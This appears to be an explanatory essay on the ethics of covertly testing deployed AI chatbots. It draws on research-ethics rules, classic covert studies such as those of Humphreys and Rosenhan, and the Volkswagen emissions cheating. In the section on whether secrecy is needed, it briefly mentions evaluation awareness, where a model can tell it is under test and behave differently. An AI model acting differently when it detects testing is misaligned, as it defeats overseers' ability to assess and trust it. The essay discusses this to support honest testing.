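# When covert testing of deployed AI systems is ethically justified

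## What covert testing is, and the rules on deceiving people in research

Covert testing means probing an AI system that is already in use without telling the company behind it. Academics, journalists, consumer groups, regulators and rival companies all do it, most often with chatbots, since anyone with an account can type a question and save the answer. Similar methods were used before AI. Sociologists have joined groups under false pretences to watch them, and civil-rights organisations have run paired tests. In a paired test, two applicants alike in all but one trait approach the same business, so any difference in treatment points to that trait. Long disputes about deception followed, and researchers now work under written rules. Most of the difficulty in applying those rules to covert testing arises because they protect people who take part in research, and a chatbot is not a person.

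Suppose an energy supplier rents a language model from another firm and uses it to run a website chatbot that answers questions about bills. The firm is the provider, the company that makes an AI system and offers it to others. The supplier is the deployer, the business or public body that uses the system on its own customers or applicants. A university researcher suspects that the chatbot fails to tell struggling customers about the supplier's hardship scheme, which lets them pay off a debt slowly. She registers under an invented name, and this false registration is called a test account. She writes that she has lost her job and cannot pay, and holds the same conversation forty times with small changes, noting each time whether the chatbot mentions the scheme. Nobody at either company knows about the test.

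In a declared audit, by contrast, the tested company knows about the test while it happens. The researcher would write to the supplier first, and the supplier could then hand over its logs or set up a copy of the chatbot so that her tests don't keep real customers waiting. But it could also quietly tune the chatbot to mention the hardship scheme in every reply until she had finished. If a company agrees in January to surprise tests at any time that year, those tests are a borderline case. Each one is covert because nobody at the company knows when it is running, but the company has accepted the secrecy in advance.

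### Silence, false identity and broken terms

The researcher in the example does not announce her test, and she misstates who she is. If the supplier's terms of use forbid false registrations, she also breaks the terms. Each of these can happen without the others, though people often treat them as one offence. A real customer who has lost her job, and who asks the chatbot about it partly to see what it will do, does not announce a test but tells no lie. An auditor whom the supplier has invited may type as an invented customer without deceiving anyone in charge. A hobbyist could break the site's terms by running ten thousand automated questions through it, yet deceive no one because he announced the plan on social media first.

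Research ethics distinguishes between giving participants false information and withholding information from them. *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, a guide for researchers at William & Mary, an American university, uses "deception" only for the former and "incomplete disclosure" for withholding a study's real purpose or nature. Deception seems to need the stronger defence. Businesses do not expect customers to explain why they are asking, so testers who keep their motives to themselves violate no reasonable expectation, but a tester who invents a job loss creates a false belief that someone may act on. Breaking the terms of service raises a separate objection, that the tester has broken a promise, and people disagree about how much moral weight a clicked agreement carries. Some researchers want companies to settle the matter with a safe harbor, an advance promise not to ban or sue testers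 who follow stated rules.

### Who a test can affect

The provider pays for the computing and may face bad publicity. The deployer may face bad publicity too, sometimes for a fault in the provider's model. A test can also affect their staff, such as the human agent who takes over a hard case from the chatbot or the safety reviewer who reads a conversation that a filter has flagged. Other users may wait longer for help. A bystander is anyone outside the test whom it affects, including that reviewer and those users, and the number of bystanders can grow quickly. For example, if the invented customer writes that she sees no way out, the supplier may send the police to the address she typed. The testers also risk exposure to disturbing material and lawsuits.

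Existing guidance on deception covers some of these parties, but in little detail. *Assessing the Acceptability of Individual Studies that use Deception* (Verbeke, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2022) analysed 55 guidance documents from around the world. Most accept deception under certain conditions, and what they say about risk is mostly about participants. Some allow only minimal risk to inadvertent bystanders. Guidelines on mystery shopping, in which paid staff pose as customers, also protect the shoppers and professionals who could lose income because of a false visit. The UK's Social Research Association wants researchers' feelings about having to deceive people to count as well. None of the documents that discuss deception explains how to estimate the size or probability of these harms, so two careful committees could read the same guidance and reach opposite decisions.

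### The Belmont Report

The American rules go back to 1974, when Congress created a national commission on the protection of people in biomedical and behavioural research. The commission's statement of principles, *The Belmont Report*, appeared in April 1979. The report cites past abuses, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld treatment from them long after it became generally available.

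The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of running their own lives, and protecting those who are less able to. According to the commission, withholding information that a person needs for a considered judgment shows a lack of respect unless there is a compelling reason to do so. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who carries its burdens. The commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate, which is relevant to tests involving low-paid chat agents.

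The commission derived the requirement of informed consent from the principle of respect for persons. For studies that full disclosure would spoil, it allowed researchers to withhold information only if doing so is truly necessary to the goals of the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate and for sharing the results with them. Debriefing means telling people after a study that the researchers deceived them, how and why. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully, and they should distinguish cases where disclosure would "destroy or invalidate the research" from cases where it would "simply inconvenience the investigator".

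This is the most useful passage in the document for anyone considering covert tests, but it covers less than it may appear to. The commission wrote about incomplete disclosure, not the use of false names. In a footnote, it also declined to make policy on social experimentation, because the problems there might differ substantially from those of medicine, and left the subject to a successor.

### The Common Rule and its definition of a human subject

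In 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, based on the Belmont principles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule governs research that federal agencies support, and the version in force as of April 2026 is still the revision known as the 2018 Common Rule. Researchers must submit their plans to an institutional review board, an ethics committee with at least five members, and normally obtain each subject's informed consent.

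Whether the rules apply depends on who counts as a human subject. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator conducting research does either of two things. The first is to obtain information or biological specimens through intervention or interaction with the person, and then use, study or analyse them. The second is to obtain, use, study, analyse or generate private information or specimens from which the person can readily be identified.

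As long as only the chatbot answers, the researcher in the energy example has no human subject and needs nobody's consent under the rule. But suppose the chatbot passes her to a human agent in ten of the forty conversations, and she also records whether the agent mentions the hardship scheme. She is now collecting information about a living person by talking to them. If a federal grant pays for her work, she needs either the agents' consent or a consent waiver, which is the board's permission to study people without their informed consent under set conditions.

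### The five waiver conditions, applied to a chatbot test

Section 46.116(f)(3) of the regulation lists five things a board must find and document before granting a general waiver. Here is how each would apply to the ten conversations with agents.

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater, in probability and size, than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A ten-minute chat about a bill passes easily. The real danger comes later, if the supplier works out which agent gave a wrong answer and punishes that person. In one board's reading, UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, "daily life" means that of the average person in the general population and not the subject's own. On that reading a tester could not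 excuse an abusive script by pointing out that chat agents receive abuse every day.

2. The researcher could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver. Guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia stresses that the test is whether the research itself would be impracticable, not whether consent would be hard to get. Agents who knew which customer was false would presumably mention the scheme to her, and the finding would be worthless. But there is a middle course. She could ask the agents, weeks ahead, to accept a few test chats at unknown times. That would require the supplier's help, so the supplier would learn that something was coming, and she would have to show that this alone would ruin the study.

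3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the researcher could not practicably do it with anonymous material. Here she wants a rate, not names, and can delete the agents' names from her transcripts the same day. A test for privacy leaks would be harder. A tester who coaxes a chatbot into revealing other customers' records holds identifiable information about living people, and those customers become human subjects although she has never spoken to them.

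4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. It is hard to see what right an agent has to know why a customer is writing. Welfare is another matter if the supplier pays agents for each case they resolve, because a false customer then takes up time that a real one would have paid for. The real customers waiting in the queue do not count under this condition, since they are not subjects.

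5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards. This is the debriefing requirement, and it runs into trouble. The researcher can reach the agents only through their employer, and a list of test conversations would show the employer exactly who had failed. She might do better to send the supplier the dates and the overall result, and ask it to inform the whole team.

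A board could well grant this waiver. Boards have granted it for bolder deceptions, in experiments where researchers measure discrimination by sending employers fake job applications without their consent. The sociologist Matthew Salganik, in the *Informed consent* section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, counts at least 117 such studies in 17 countries and reports that dozens of boards have found them consistent with the Common Rule. Four features together make these studies permissible, and Salganik considers each one critical: the harm to employers is limited, a reliable measure of discrimination has great social value, other ways of measuring it are weak, and people already expect some deception in job applications. The last is perhaps the most relevant to chatbots, whose makers know that people type made-up things into them.

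### Deception and debriefing in psychology

Psychologists use deception in laboratory experiments often enough to have professional standards for it. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids a deceptive study unless its significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. It also forbids deceiving prospective participants about research that could reasonably be expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, however valuable the result. Psychologists must explain the deception to participants as early as is feasible, preferably when their participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and must let them withdraw their data.

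Standard 8.08 covers debriefing. Psychologists must promptly give participants a chance to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and must take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions participants still hold. If scientific or humane reasons justify delaying or withholding this information, psychologists must take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that the procedures have harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to minimise that harm. Under William & Mary's version, a debriefing states the study's true purpose, specifies what the researchers withheld or falsified and why they had to, and lets participants ask questions.

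The American Psychological Association is rewriting its ethics code. The December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), moves deception from Standard 8.07 to 7.06 and debriefing from 8.08 to 7.07, with much the same content. It would also require psychologists who work outside any institution or funding agency to meet standards comparable to those of board-approved research, which would matter for independent testers who are psychologists. The association's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, suggests that the revision was still a draft in August 2026 and that 8.07 and 8.08 still applied.

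Some of these standards, such as the search for an honest alternative and the duty to explain afterwards, carry over well to companies if the energy supplier is treated as the deceived participant, but the right to withdraw data does not. A researcher loses a fortieth of her sample if an agent asks her to delete one conversation. A supplier with the same right could erase every unfavourable finding about its own product, so the research would protect the supplier rather than its customers.

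### Why falling outside the rules settles little

Most chatbot tests never go before a review board. Neither a language model nor a company is a living individual, so a tester who reads only the machine's replies and collects no one's private details studies no human subject. Even when staff answer, the Common Rule may not apply. It does not cover work without a federal connection. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which a firm's private check on a competitor's product may well not be. It also excludes journalism that focuses directly on particular individuals, and evidence that criminal-justice agencies gather under legal authority solely for investigations. The Congressional Research Service's list of questions that AI raises for the Common Rule includes whether the rule's protections suffice when developers build AI applications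 from identifiable records, and whether AI makes anonymous records easier to trace to the people they describe. The list does not include tests of AI products. The situation is different when researchers study people, as University of Zurich researchers did when they posted AI-written arguments to Reddit users who did not know about the experiment.

The simplest covert tests, which have no human subject, raise almost no ethical problem. Suppose a researcher asks a public chatbot forty questions from an ordinary account, within its terms of service, and no employee ever sees the conversation. She has used a little computing power for the product's intended purpose, and it is hard to say whom she has wronged.

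As a general argument, though, it fails, because whether the rule applies depends on things other than harm. A professor on a federal grant, a reporter and a rival company could each send the same false story to the same chat agent and waste ten minutes of the agent's time, but only the professor would clearly need a board's permission. Even when a board does review a study, it considers only some of the risks. Under the regulation, boards must not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of research. A board that approved the energy study would therefore not have asked whether publication might teach other suppliers to hide their hardship schemes better, or might damage a company unfairly.

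The Common Rule exempts some low-risk studies of people from most of its requirements, including studies of "benign behavioral interventions" such as online games and puzzles. The exemption for these interventions does not apply if the researcher deceives subjects about the nature or purpose of the research, unless they agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled. So the drafters did not consider deception harmless just because a study is brief and painless.

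None of this makes unreviewed tests wrong. The draft psychology code includes a sensible warning that the lack of a standard on some conduct does not make that conduct ethical or unethical. Someone still has to argue that a test is justified, and *Bit by Bit* offers the employment studies as the example to compare that argument with. The book also advises that anyone who works without any consent is in a gray area and should expect to defend the decision.

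### Five questions for any covert test

The rules were designed for research subjects, but the concerns behind them extend to anyone a test affects. Five questions apply those concerns to AI products.

1. Who is deceived? A false birth date in a registration form may mislead only a program. The same date may also mislead a safety reviewer, who then spends an hour worrying about a child who does not exist.

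2. Is secrecy needed? The commission's line between research that disclosure would invalidate and research that it would merely make less convenient applies here directly. With AI systems there is a further complication, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that has it may behave differently under test even if its makers do nothing.

3. Who bears the cost? The answer should include bystanders and the testers themselves, and should separate a cost to a company's reputation from a cost to a person's job or safety.

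4. What is disclosed afterwards, and to whom? People whom the test misled may be owed a debriefing. A company has a different claim, the right of reply, which means receiving the findings and a chance to answer before publication. Users of the product may have the most pressing claim of all if the test has found something dangerous.

5. Whose interest does the test serve? A test can protect the public, advance a career, win a lawsuit or improve a competitor's product, and often does more than one of these. The motive does not change what happened to the chat agent, but it bears on whether anyone could fairly ask the agent to put up with it.

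## Covert observation of people: Humphreys, Rosenhan and the dispute that followed

Two studies from around 1970 still shape arguments about covert research. The sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets, traced them and later interviewed them at home under a pretext. The psychologist David Rosenhan reported that healthy people had lied their way into psychiatric hospitals. Critics cite both studies as warnings, while defenders credit both with improving institutions. The men Humphreys deceived risked arrest if anyone identified them, whereas Rosenhan deceived doctors and nurses who had power over their patients. Much of the later dispute is about whether that difference matters.

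### Humphreys and the men in the park restrooms

Humphreys completed the research as a doctoral dissertation in 1968 and published it as a book, *Tearoom Trade*, in 1970. "Tearooms" were public toilets where men met for sex, which was then illegal. Humphreys offered to watch for police cars at several of them, which gave him a reason to stay and observe. *Framing "Deception" and "Covertness" in Research* (Yanow and Schwartz-Shea, 2018) defends the study and describes its two phases. In the first, which lasted two years, Humphreys told about a dozen men that he was a researcher and interviewed them at length, but the rest knew him only as the lookout. He wrote down what the men and their cars looked like, along with the license plate numbers.

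The second phase involved more lying. Humphreys posed as a market researcher to get friendly police officers to show him the vehicle registers, and he matched the plates to names and addresses. A year later he changed his appearance and visited the men as an interviewer for a social health survey. The survey was real, but the men did not know why he had picked them. He wanted to see how the men lived and to study a representative group, since the dozen who had agreed to talk might have been unusual.

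Some of Humphreys's colleagues learned about the methods only after he had finished. Several petitioned the university president to take away his degree, and about half the department's members left for other universities the following year. The book still won an award from the Society for the Study of Social Problems. Joan Sieber, who writes on research ethics, credits it with helping persuade police departments to stop spending resources on these arrests. There is no evidence that the research harmed any of the men. Marzano (2021), in *Covert Research Ethics*, goes further, calling the harm from covert ethnography in general, including this case, negligible to non-existent.

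This is good evidence about what happened, but weaker evidence about whether Humphreys should have taken the risk. For a year or more he held records that could link men's names and addresses to a crime. If the records had been stolen or a court had ordered him to hand them over, the men could have lost their jobs and marriages, and they had no chance to refuse. Humphreys later conceded that the home visits could have endangered them. Sieber and her co-author Martin Tolich conclude that he could not have obtained consent in the first phase, but that he should have interviewed more willing men instead of tracing others through their license plates. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea reply that finding each willing man took a long time and also risked exposure, and that without the home visits the book would probably have done less to reduce stigma. They may be right about the book, but the men he traced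 bore a risk they knew nothing about, mostly for the benefit of others.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

Rosenhan, who taught at Stanford, published "On Being Sane in Insane Places" in the journal *Science* in 1973. As Undark (2019) recounts in a review of a later book about the study, healthy people went to psychiatric hospitals and said they heard voices saying "thud", "empty" and "hollow". Twelve hospitals admitted them on that complaint alone, usually with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The eight "pseudopatients", who included Rosenhan, used false names, and those who worked in mental health hid their occupations. Once inside, they behaved normally, apart from pretending to swallow their medication, and took notes on how the staff treated patients. Rosenhan reported stays of between 7 and 52 days.

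At the first hospital, only the administrator and the chief psychologist knew who Rosenhan was. He called the concealment distasteful but necessary. If staff had known about the study, nobody could have told whether they spotted a false patient through diagnostic skill or gossip. He did not name the hospitals or their staff in the paper.

Rosenhan's second experiment involved a teaching hospital whose staff doubted that they would make the same mistake. He told them that he would send one or more pseudopatients over the next three months. Of the 193 patients who arrived in that time, 41 were confidently identified as impostors by at least one member of staff. No pseudopatient came, because the volunteer fell ill on the day. The hospital had agreed to this in advance, much as a company might agree to surprise tests during a year, but the test still harmed bystanders, because people who had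 come for help met staff who suspected them of faking. The result also supports Rosenhan's argument for secrecy, since the warning alone seems to have changed how the staff judged patients.

In 2019 the journalist Susannah Cahalan published *The Great Pretender*, her investigation of the study. According to Social Science Space, she set out to amplify Rosenhan's work and was shocked to find much of the data embellished and "very possibly fabricated". Hospital records show that Rosenhan, at his own admission, reported far more than hearing three odd words. He apparently spoke of suicidal thoughts and of putting copper pots over his ears to keep the voices out. Admitting a man who said these things is much more defensible than the paper suggests. Cahalan also found a ninth volunteer, Harry Lando, who had liked his hospital and whom Rosenhan had dropped from the results. She could identify only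 one of the other seven pseudopatients in the paper, and she came to suspect that Rosenhan had invented some of the rest.

These findings damage the usual defence of the study. A year before Cahalan's book, Yanow and Schwartz-Shea had counted the study's influence on the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis among the benefits that justified the deception. But knowledge that a deception did not produce cannot justify it. Rosenhan also hid the names of the hospitals, which protected their staff but made it very hard for anyone there to recognise the episode and contradict him. People who test chatbots can do better by keeping complete transcripts for the company to compare with its own logs.

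### Erikson and Baumrind against deception

The sociologist Kai Erikson objected to disguised research before either study appeared. In *A Comment on Disguised Observation in Sociology* (1967), he proposed that sociologists should not misrepresent their identity to enter a private domain otherwise closed to them, or misrepresent the character of their research. He thought that disguise wrongs the people under study, who cannot refuse what they do not know about. He also thought that it harms other sociologists, because people will be less willing to admit members of a profession with a reputation for spying.

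Humphreys discussed Erikson's objections in his book. He doubted that any method is free of potential harm, and he wrote that refusing to study a harassed group does not protect it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the topic was off limits, but it does not show that he had to use the methods he did.

Erikson's later quarrel with the criminologist Richard Leo suggests that lying troubled him at least as much as secrecy. Leo spent two years negotiating access to a large police department and told the detectives he was a researcher. To win their trust, he shaved off his beard, cut his hair and feigned conservative politics, and eventually they let him watch interrogations. Appeal courts and the US Supreme Court later cited his work. Erikson thought Leo should not have done the study if access required him to lie repeatedly about himself.

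The psychologist Diana Baumrind took a stricter position. In an essay for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, published in the appendix to its *Belmont Report*, she argued that research on people without their knowledge and informed consent is "unethical under all circumstances", whether or not it does any further harm. Subjects trust the researcher to be honest, and the researcher uses that trust to take away their choice about how to spend their time and what to reveal. Good results do not justify this, because they benefit science or society while the harm falls on the subject. A doctor may weigh a treatment's risks against its benefits for the same patient, but may not decide on the patient's behalf to accept those risks for the benefit of humanity.

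Baumrind also doubted that debriefing could repair the harm. Her main example was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Telling the volunteers the truth afterwards could not change the fact that they had obeyed, or that someone they trusted had led them into it. A researcher in this position must either hide the truth or force a painful insight on people who never asked for it. Psychologists called this a moral dilemma, but Baumrind replied that they had created it themselves when they designed the experiment, and that they should design a different one.

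Baumrind's evidence that deception does lasting harm is weaker than her argument from principle. Her most detailed case is her former secretary, who received false praise in an experiment as a student and told nobody for eight years because she felt vaguely ashamed. Baumrind also cites studies in which deceived subjects became less trusting of experimenters. On the other side, a psychiatrist who interviewed 32 of Milgram's subjects found no signs of harm, although historians working in the archives have since questioned Milgram's account of how he debriefed people. Deception probably does lasting harm to a few people and very little to most. Baumrind could accept that and still object, because she thinks deception wrongs people by taking away their choice.

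### Accountability in powerful roles

In 1973 the sociologist John Galliher replied to this way of thinking in "The Protection of Human Subjects". He argued that people acting for governments, businesses and other publicly accountable organisations cannot claim the same privacy for their conduct in those roles as for their private lives. Under a strict consent rule, anyone who can easily refuse can block a study, so the rule protects an official with something to hide better than a student who needs the course credit. On Galliher's view, Rosenhan's deception is much easier to defend than Humphreys's, at least if Rosenhan reported it honestly.

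Albert Reiss, another sociologist, made a more careful version of the argument in a paper for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. He held that researchers do not always need the consent of people whose position lets them block an inquiry into their official roles. If a police chief refused to let researchers interview officers about their work, but the officers were willing to talk off duty, Reiss thought the officers' consent should be enough. Canada adopted a similar principle in its 2010 research policy, which Yanow and Schwartz-Shea quote with approval. Under the policy, researchers whose work challenges the practices of a corporation or government do not need its permission, and ethics boards should recognise that such work may legitimately harm people in power.

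This supports the view that a company has no veto over research on its products. It gives much weaker support to the view that researchers may lie to the company's employees, since the officers in Reiss's example know whom they are talking to. Power also varies within an organisation. *Reconsidering the Value of Covert Research* (Roulet and Gill, 2017) describes a study of a Chinese factory with 14,000 workers, in which the researcher Ethan Bernstein placed three students on the production lines as ordinary employees. Only the general manager and the heads of personnel and operations knew who they were. The study found that workers who had some privacy departed from standard procedures in ways that raised output but that managers would have stopped if they had noticed. The company had therefore agreed to research on workers who had something to lose and had not agreed to it themselves.

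Marzano describes the reverse case, in which a researcher took a job at an electronics factory and hid her purpose from the management. She felt worse over time about deceiving her co-workers, so she told some of them the truth and gave one a say in how the research should continue. If accountability is the reason for secrecy, this arrangement is better than Bernstein's, because it keeps the secret from the managers, who hold the power, and shares it with some of the workers.

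### Covert work without a lie

Paul Spicker, who works on public policy, believes much of the dispute confuses covert research with deception. In *Ethical covert research* (2011), he calls research covert if the researcher does not disclose it to the people it concerns, and deceptive if the researcher misrepresents what is going on. Someone who stands by a road and counts the drivers using mobile phones is doing covert research but deceives nobody. Milgram's volunteers knew they were in a study, but he lied to them about its purpose. Many of the standard objections to covert research, such as the betrayal of trust and the strain of keeping up a false story, are really objections to deception.

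Spicker adds that people have no right to control information about their public acts, so consent to observing those acts is irrelevant. An act is public because of its nature, not its location. A conversation in a bank can be private, while a government's formal decisions are public even when made in a closed room. Spicker thinks researchers studying a public function may put themselves in the place of service users or "mystery shoppers". *Research Is Not a Private Matter* (Spicker, 2021) also objects that ethics rules tie privacy to control and control to consent, which is right in some cases but wrong as a general rule.

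The distinction is useful, though mystery shopping can fall on either side of it, depending on whether the shopper invents a need. Rosenhan's volunteers invented one. Spicker criticises that study sharply and calls the volunteers' risk of permanent damage from wrong treatment "staggering". Yanow and Schwartz-Shea are less critical, partly because they use the word "deception" mainly for cases where people know that they are taking part in research. That usage understates the seriousness of the false symptoms, which led doctors to admit the volunteers to hospital and prescribe them drugs.

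The sociologist David Calvey offers a cleaner example of concealment. He worked for six months as a bouncer in Manchester without revealing his research. He really did the job, so his colleagues were wrong only about his purpose. In AHRECS's *Don't mention the c word*, published in 2018, he describes covert research as a continuum and points out that some researchers conceal things without meaning to. Roulet and Gill agree that few studies are fully open or fully secret. Calvey's account also shows that secrecy can create ethical problems even when nobody lies. He witnessed violence, and to keep his place he had to accept the bouncers' moral code without trying to change it, although people hurt at the door might have wanted him to speak up.

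A real customer who asks the energy supplier's chatbot about her own debt conceals no more than Calvey did. But she could not easily repeat the conversation forty times with small changes, as a researcher would need to do to measure how often the chatbot fails. Testers therefore have a reason to invent people, and they need to justify inventing them as well as keeping the test secret.

### Bok's test and the secret-shopper patients

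The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a test for such inventions in *Lying* (1978). Anyone considering a lie should first look for an honest way to reach the same end, then set out the moral reasons for and against the lie, and then ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons. That public must include people who take the perspective of the deceived, because liars tend to overrate their own excuses. Bok wanted an actual debate before public authorities used deception. Unmarked police cars can pass this test because drivers know that the police use them and can object to the policy, even though they do not know which cars to look out for.

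Covert testing could work in the same way. A consumer group could announce that it tests chatbots under invented names and publish its rules, but keep the dates to itself. Humphreys's home visits would do badly on Bok's test, since men with a criminal secret would be very unlikely to agree to let a stranger trace them through police records. In her essay, Baumrind recommended a practical version of the idea, in which researchers who plan to deceive people first show the plan to a representative sample of similar people. This did not soften her own objection to deception. Still, a tester would learn more by asking a dozen former chat agents about a script than by only imagining their reaction.

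Doctors have disagreed about using secret shoppers, also called simulated patients, who phone or visit a practice with an invented complaint and report on what happens. In 2008 the American Medical Association's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs recommended endorsing them as one way to improve care. Opponents worried that false patients would take up time that sick people needed, and that doctors would start to doubt their real patients. The association's delegates sent the proposal back, and it does not seem to have become policy. The worry about time is serious in an emergency department but much less so for a phone call to a receptionist.

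The US health department planned a study in which callers would pose as patients and phone more than 4,000 practices to find out how hard it was to get an appointment with a primary care doctor. It shelved the plan in 2011 after critics accused the government of spying on doctors. Karin Rhodes and Franklin Miller responded in "Simulated Patient Studies: An Ethical Analysis" (2012). They concluded that such studies can be ethical, and can meet the federal conditions for waiving consent, if they have enough social value and pose little risk to the people who answer.

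Rhodes had already used the method in a 2011 study with Joanna Bisgaier, in which callers posed as mothers seeking a specialist appointment for a child and phoned 273 Chicago-area clinics twice. The clinics refused 66% of the callers who said the child had public insurance and 11% of those who said the insurance was private. A questionnaire would be a poor substitute, because a clinic that turns away poor children has an obvious reason not to say so. Rhodes and Miller seem to be right about calls like these, because a receptionist loses only a few minutes, the caller can cancel any appointment at once, and the researchers need not name anyone. These reasons do not justify Rosenhan's study, in which volunteers occupied hospital beds, some of them for weeks.

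### When the thing observed is a product

The subjects of all these studies were people. The argument from privacy is much weaker when the subject is a company's chatbot, because a chatbot has no private life and a company that offers a chatbot to the public is doing something public in Spicker's sense. Privacy becomes a concern again only if the test draws out information about other customers or the tester keeps records about individual employees.

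Dignity also matters less. Baumrind feared that deceived people would stop trusting their own judgment, or would learn something painful about themselves. A company can lose money and reputation, but it has no self-esteem to injure and no good claim not to be told that its product fails people in debt. Erikson's first rule also barely applies to a service that anyone may join, because the tester enters no private domain. His second rule still applies, so if the company asks a tester directly whether she is doing research, a false answer needs its own defence.

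A few writers ask whether people could wrong an AI system by deceiving it. *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, 2025) counts deception among the safety practices that would raise ethical questions if used on humans or animals. The worry depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which nobody has settled. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it cares about being honest with Claude, but weighs this against the need to test the model in artificial scenarios. If a false story about an electricity bill wrongs a chatbot at all, the wrong is presumably small, and users type false stories into chatbots every day.

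The argument from trust still applies to AI testing, but here it protects the staff who respond to users in trouble and need to be able to believe them. The company itself does not confide in its users as a volunteer confides in a psychologist. Baumrind cites a warning from the psychologist John Jung that experiments staging emergencies in public may teach passers-by to suspect that a person in distress is part of a study, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. If testers send hundreds of invented suicidal messages, safety reviewers could come to suspect real ones too. This risk is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and someone could die if a reviewer dismissed a real message. Erikson's point about the profession also applies. A company that catches testers lying may close accounts and tighten its identity checks, which would make it harder for honest researchers to get access.

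Harm to staff is the most concrete objection that remains. Baumrind discusses a field experiment in which a woman whose shoe had a broken heel went into shoe shops when customers outnumbered sales staff. She rejected every pair the salesman showed her, while a friend secretly took notes on his behaviour. A salesman on commission could have lost money. The human agents who take over from a chatbot are in a similar position, and Galliher's argument does little to justify testing them covertly, because a low-paid chat agent does not hold the sort of role he had in mind. Their interests also conflict with the lesson of Rosenhan's study, that someone should be able to check a covert tester's claims. The best compromise is probably to give the company everything the chatbot wrote and let an independent researcher check the conversations with staff.

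## Is secrecy needed? Volkswagen's emissions software and its counterparts in AI

The main argument for secrecy is that a company that knows about a test can change the result. Volkswagen did this for years. Its diesel cars carried software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while a test was running. Researchers exposed the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and they do not seem to have lied to Volkswagen. The case shows that some tests fail if the company can anticipate them, but it gives much less support to testers using false names and invented stories.

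### How the researchers got the cars

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that supplies regulators with data, asked for bids to test diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. West Virginia University won the contract. According to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016), the team planned to drive on the East Coast but could not find diesel cars there, so it moved to southern California. Two rental agencies supplied a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW X5, and a private owner supplied a Volkswagen Passat.

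*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides on the rollers of a laboratory at the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator. On the road, measured with portable instruments, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a mountain route. ICCT's John German told the Ann Arbor Observer that the team thought its equipment had broken until it got low readings from the BMW.

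Anyone may rent a car and measure its exhaust, and the manufacturer has no particular right to be told. German mentions no notice to Volkswagen before a courtesy copy of the report, sent two days before its release in May 2014. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) includes a timeline showing that the team had already presented its data at a workshop that March. The state regulator knew about the study early on because it lent the team the laboratory. This is a good arrangement for a covert test because an outside body with no stake in the result can confirm what the testers did.

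Two days was little time for Volkswagen to reply, and would have been unfair if the report had accused the company of anything. But the report called the cars Vehicles A, B and C and warned against generalising from only three. The testers' motives also look sound. Foundations pay for most of ICCT's work, and after the scandal broke, John German's boss forbade him to advise hedge funds.

### What the secrecy contributed

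Before the scandal, American regulators tested diesel passenger cars only in laboratories, under a fixed procedure. Dan Carder, who directs the West Virginia centre, compared this to "giving a student all the questions" before an exam. According to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, Volkswagen's software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and cut emissions when the readings matched those of a test.

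The road tests worked because they did not look like the official procedure. They would probably have worked even if Volkswagen had known about them, since the three cars had left the factory long before and the company would have needed access to them to change anything.

An AI provider is in a much stronger position because most chatbots run on the provider's own servers, where it can change the product for everyone within minutes, or for a single account. Some physical products now allow this too. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a later software update. Secrecy therefore matters more when testing a chatbot than it did in the test that caught Volkswagen.

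The road tests showed the gap but not its cause. Volkswagen disputed the findings, then recalled the cars, but emissions were still high when California retested some of the repaired ones. The company admitted the cause in September 2015, after the state and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The Ann Arbor Observer cites press accounts that Volkswagen confessed only when the EPA refused to certify its 2016 diesels. Outside testers can show that a product behaves differently in use, but they usually need someone with legal power to find out why.

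The EPA then changed its methods and warned all carmakers by letter that it might test any vehicle under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use (EPA, 2015). "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," the agency's Christopher Grundler said, as quoted in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. Carmakers are now in the position of the drivers in Sissela Bok's example, who know that police use unmarked cars but not which cars they are.

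### Defeat devices in AI

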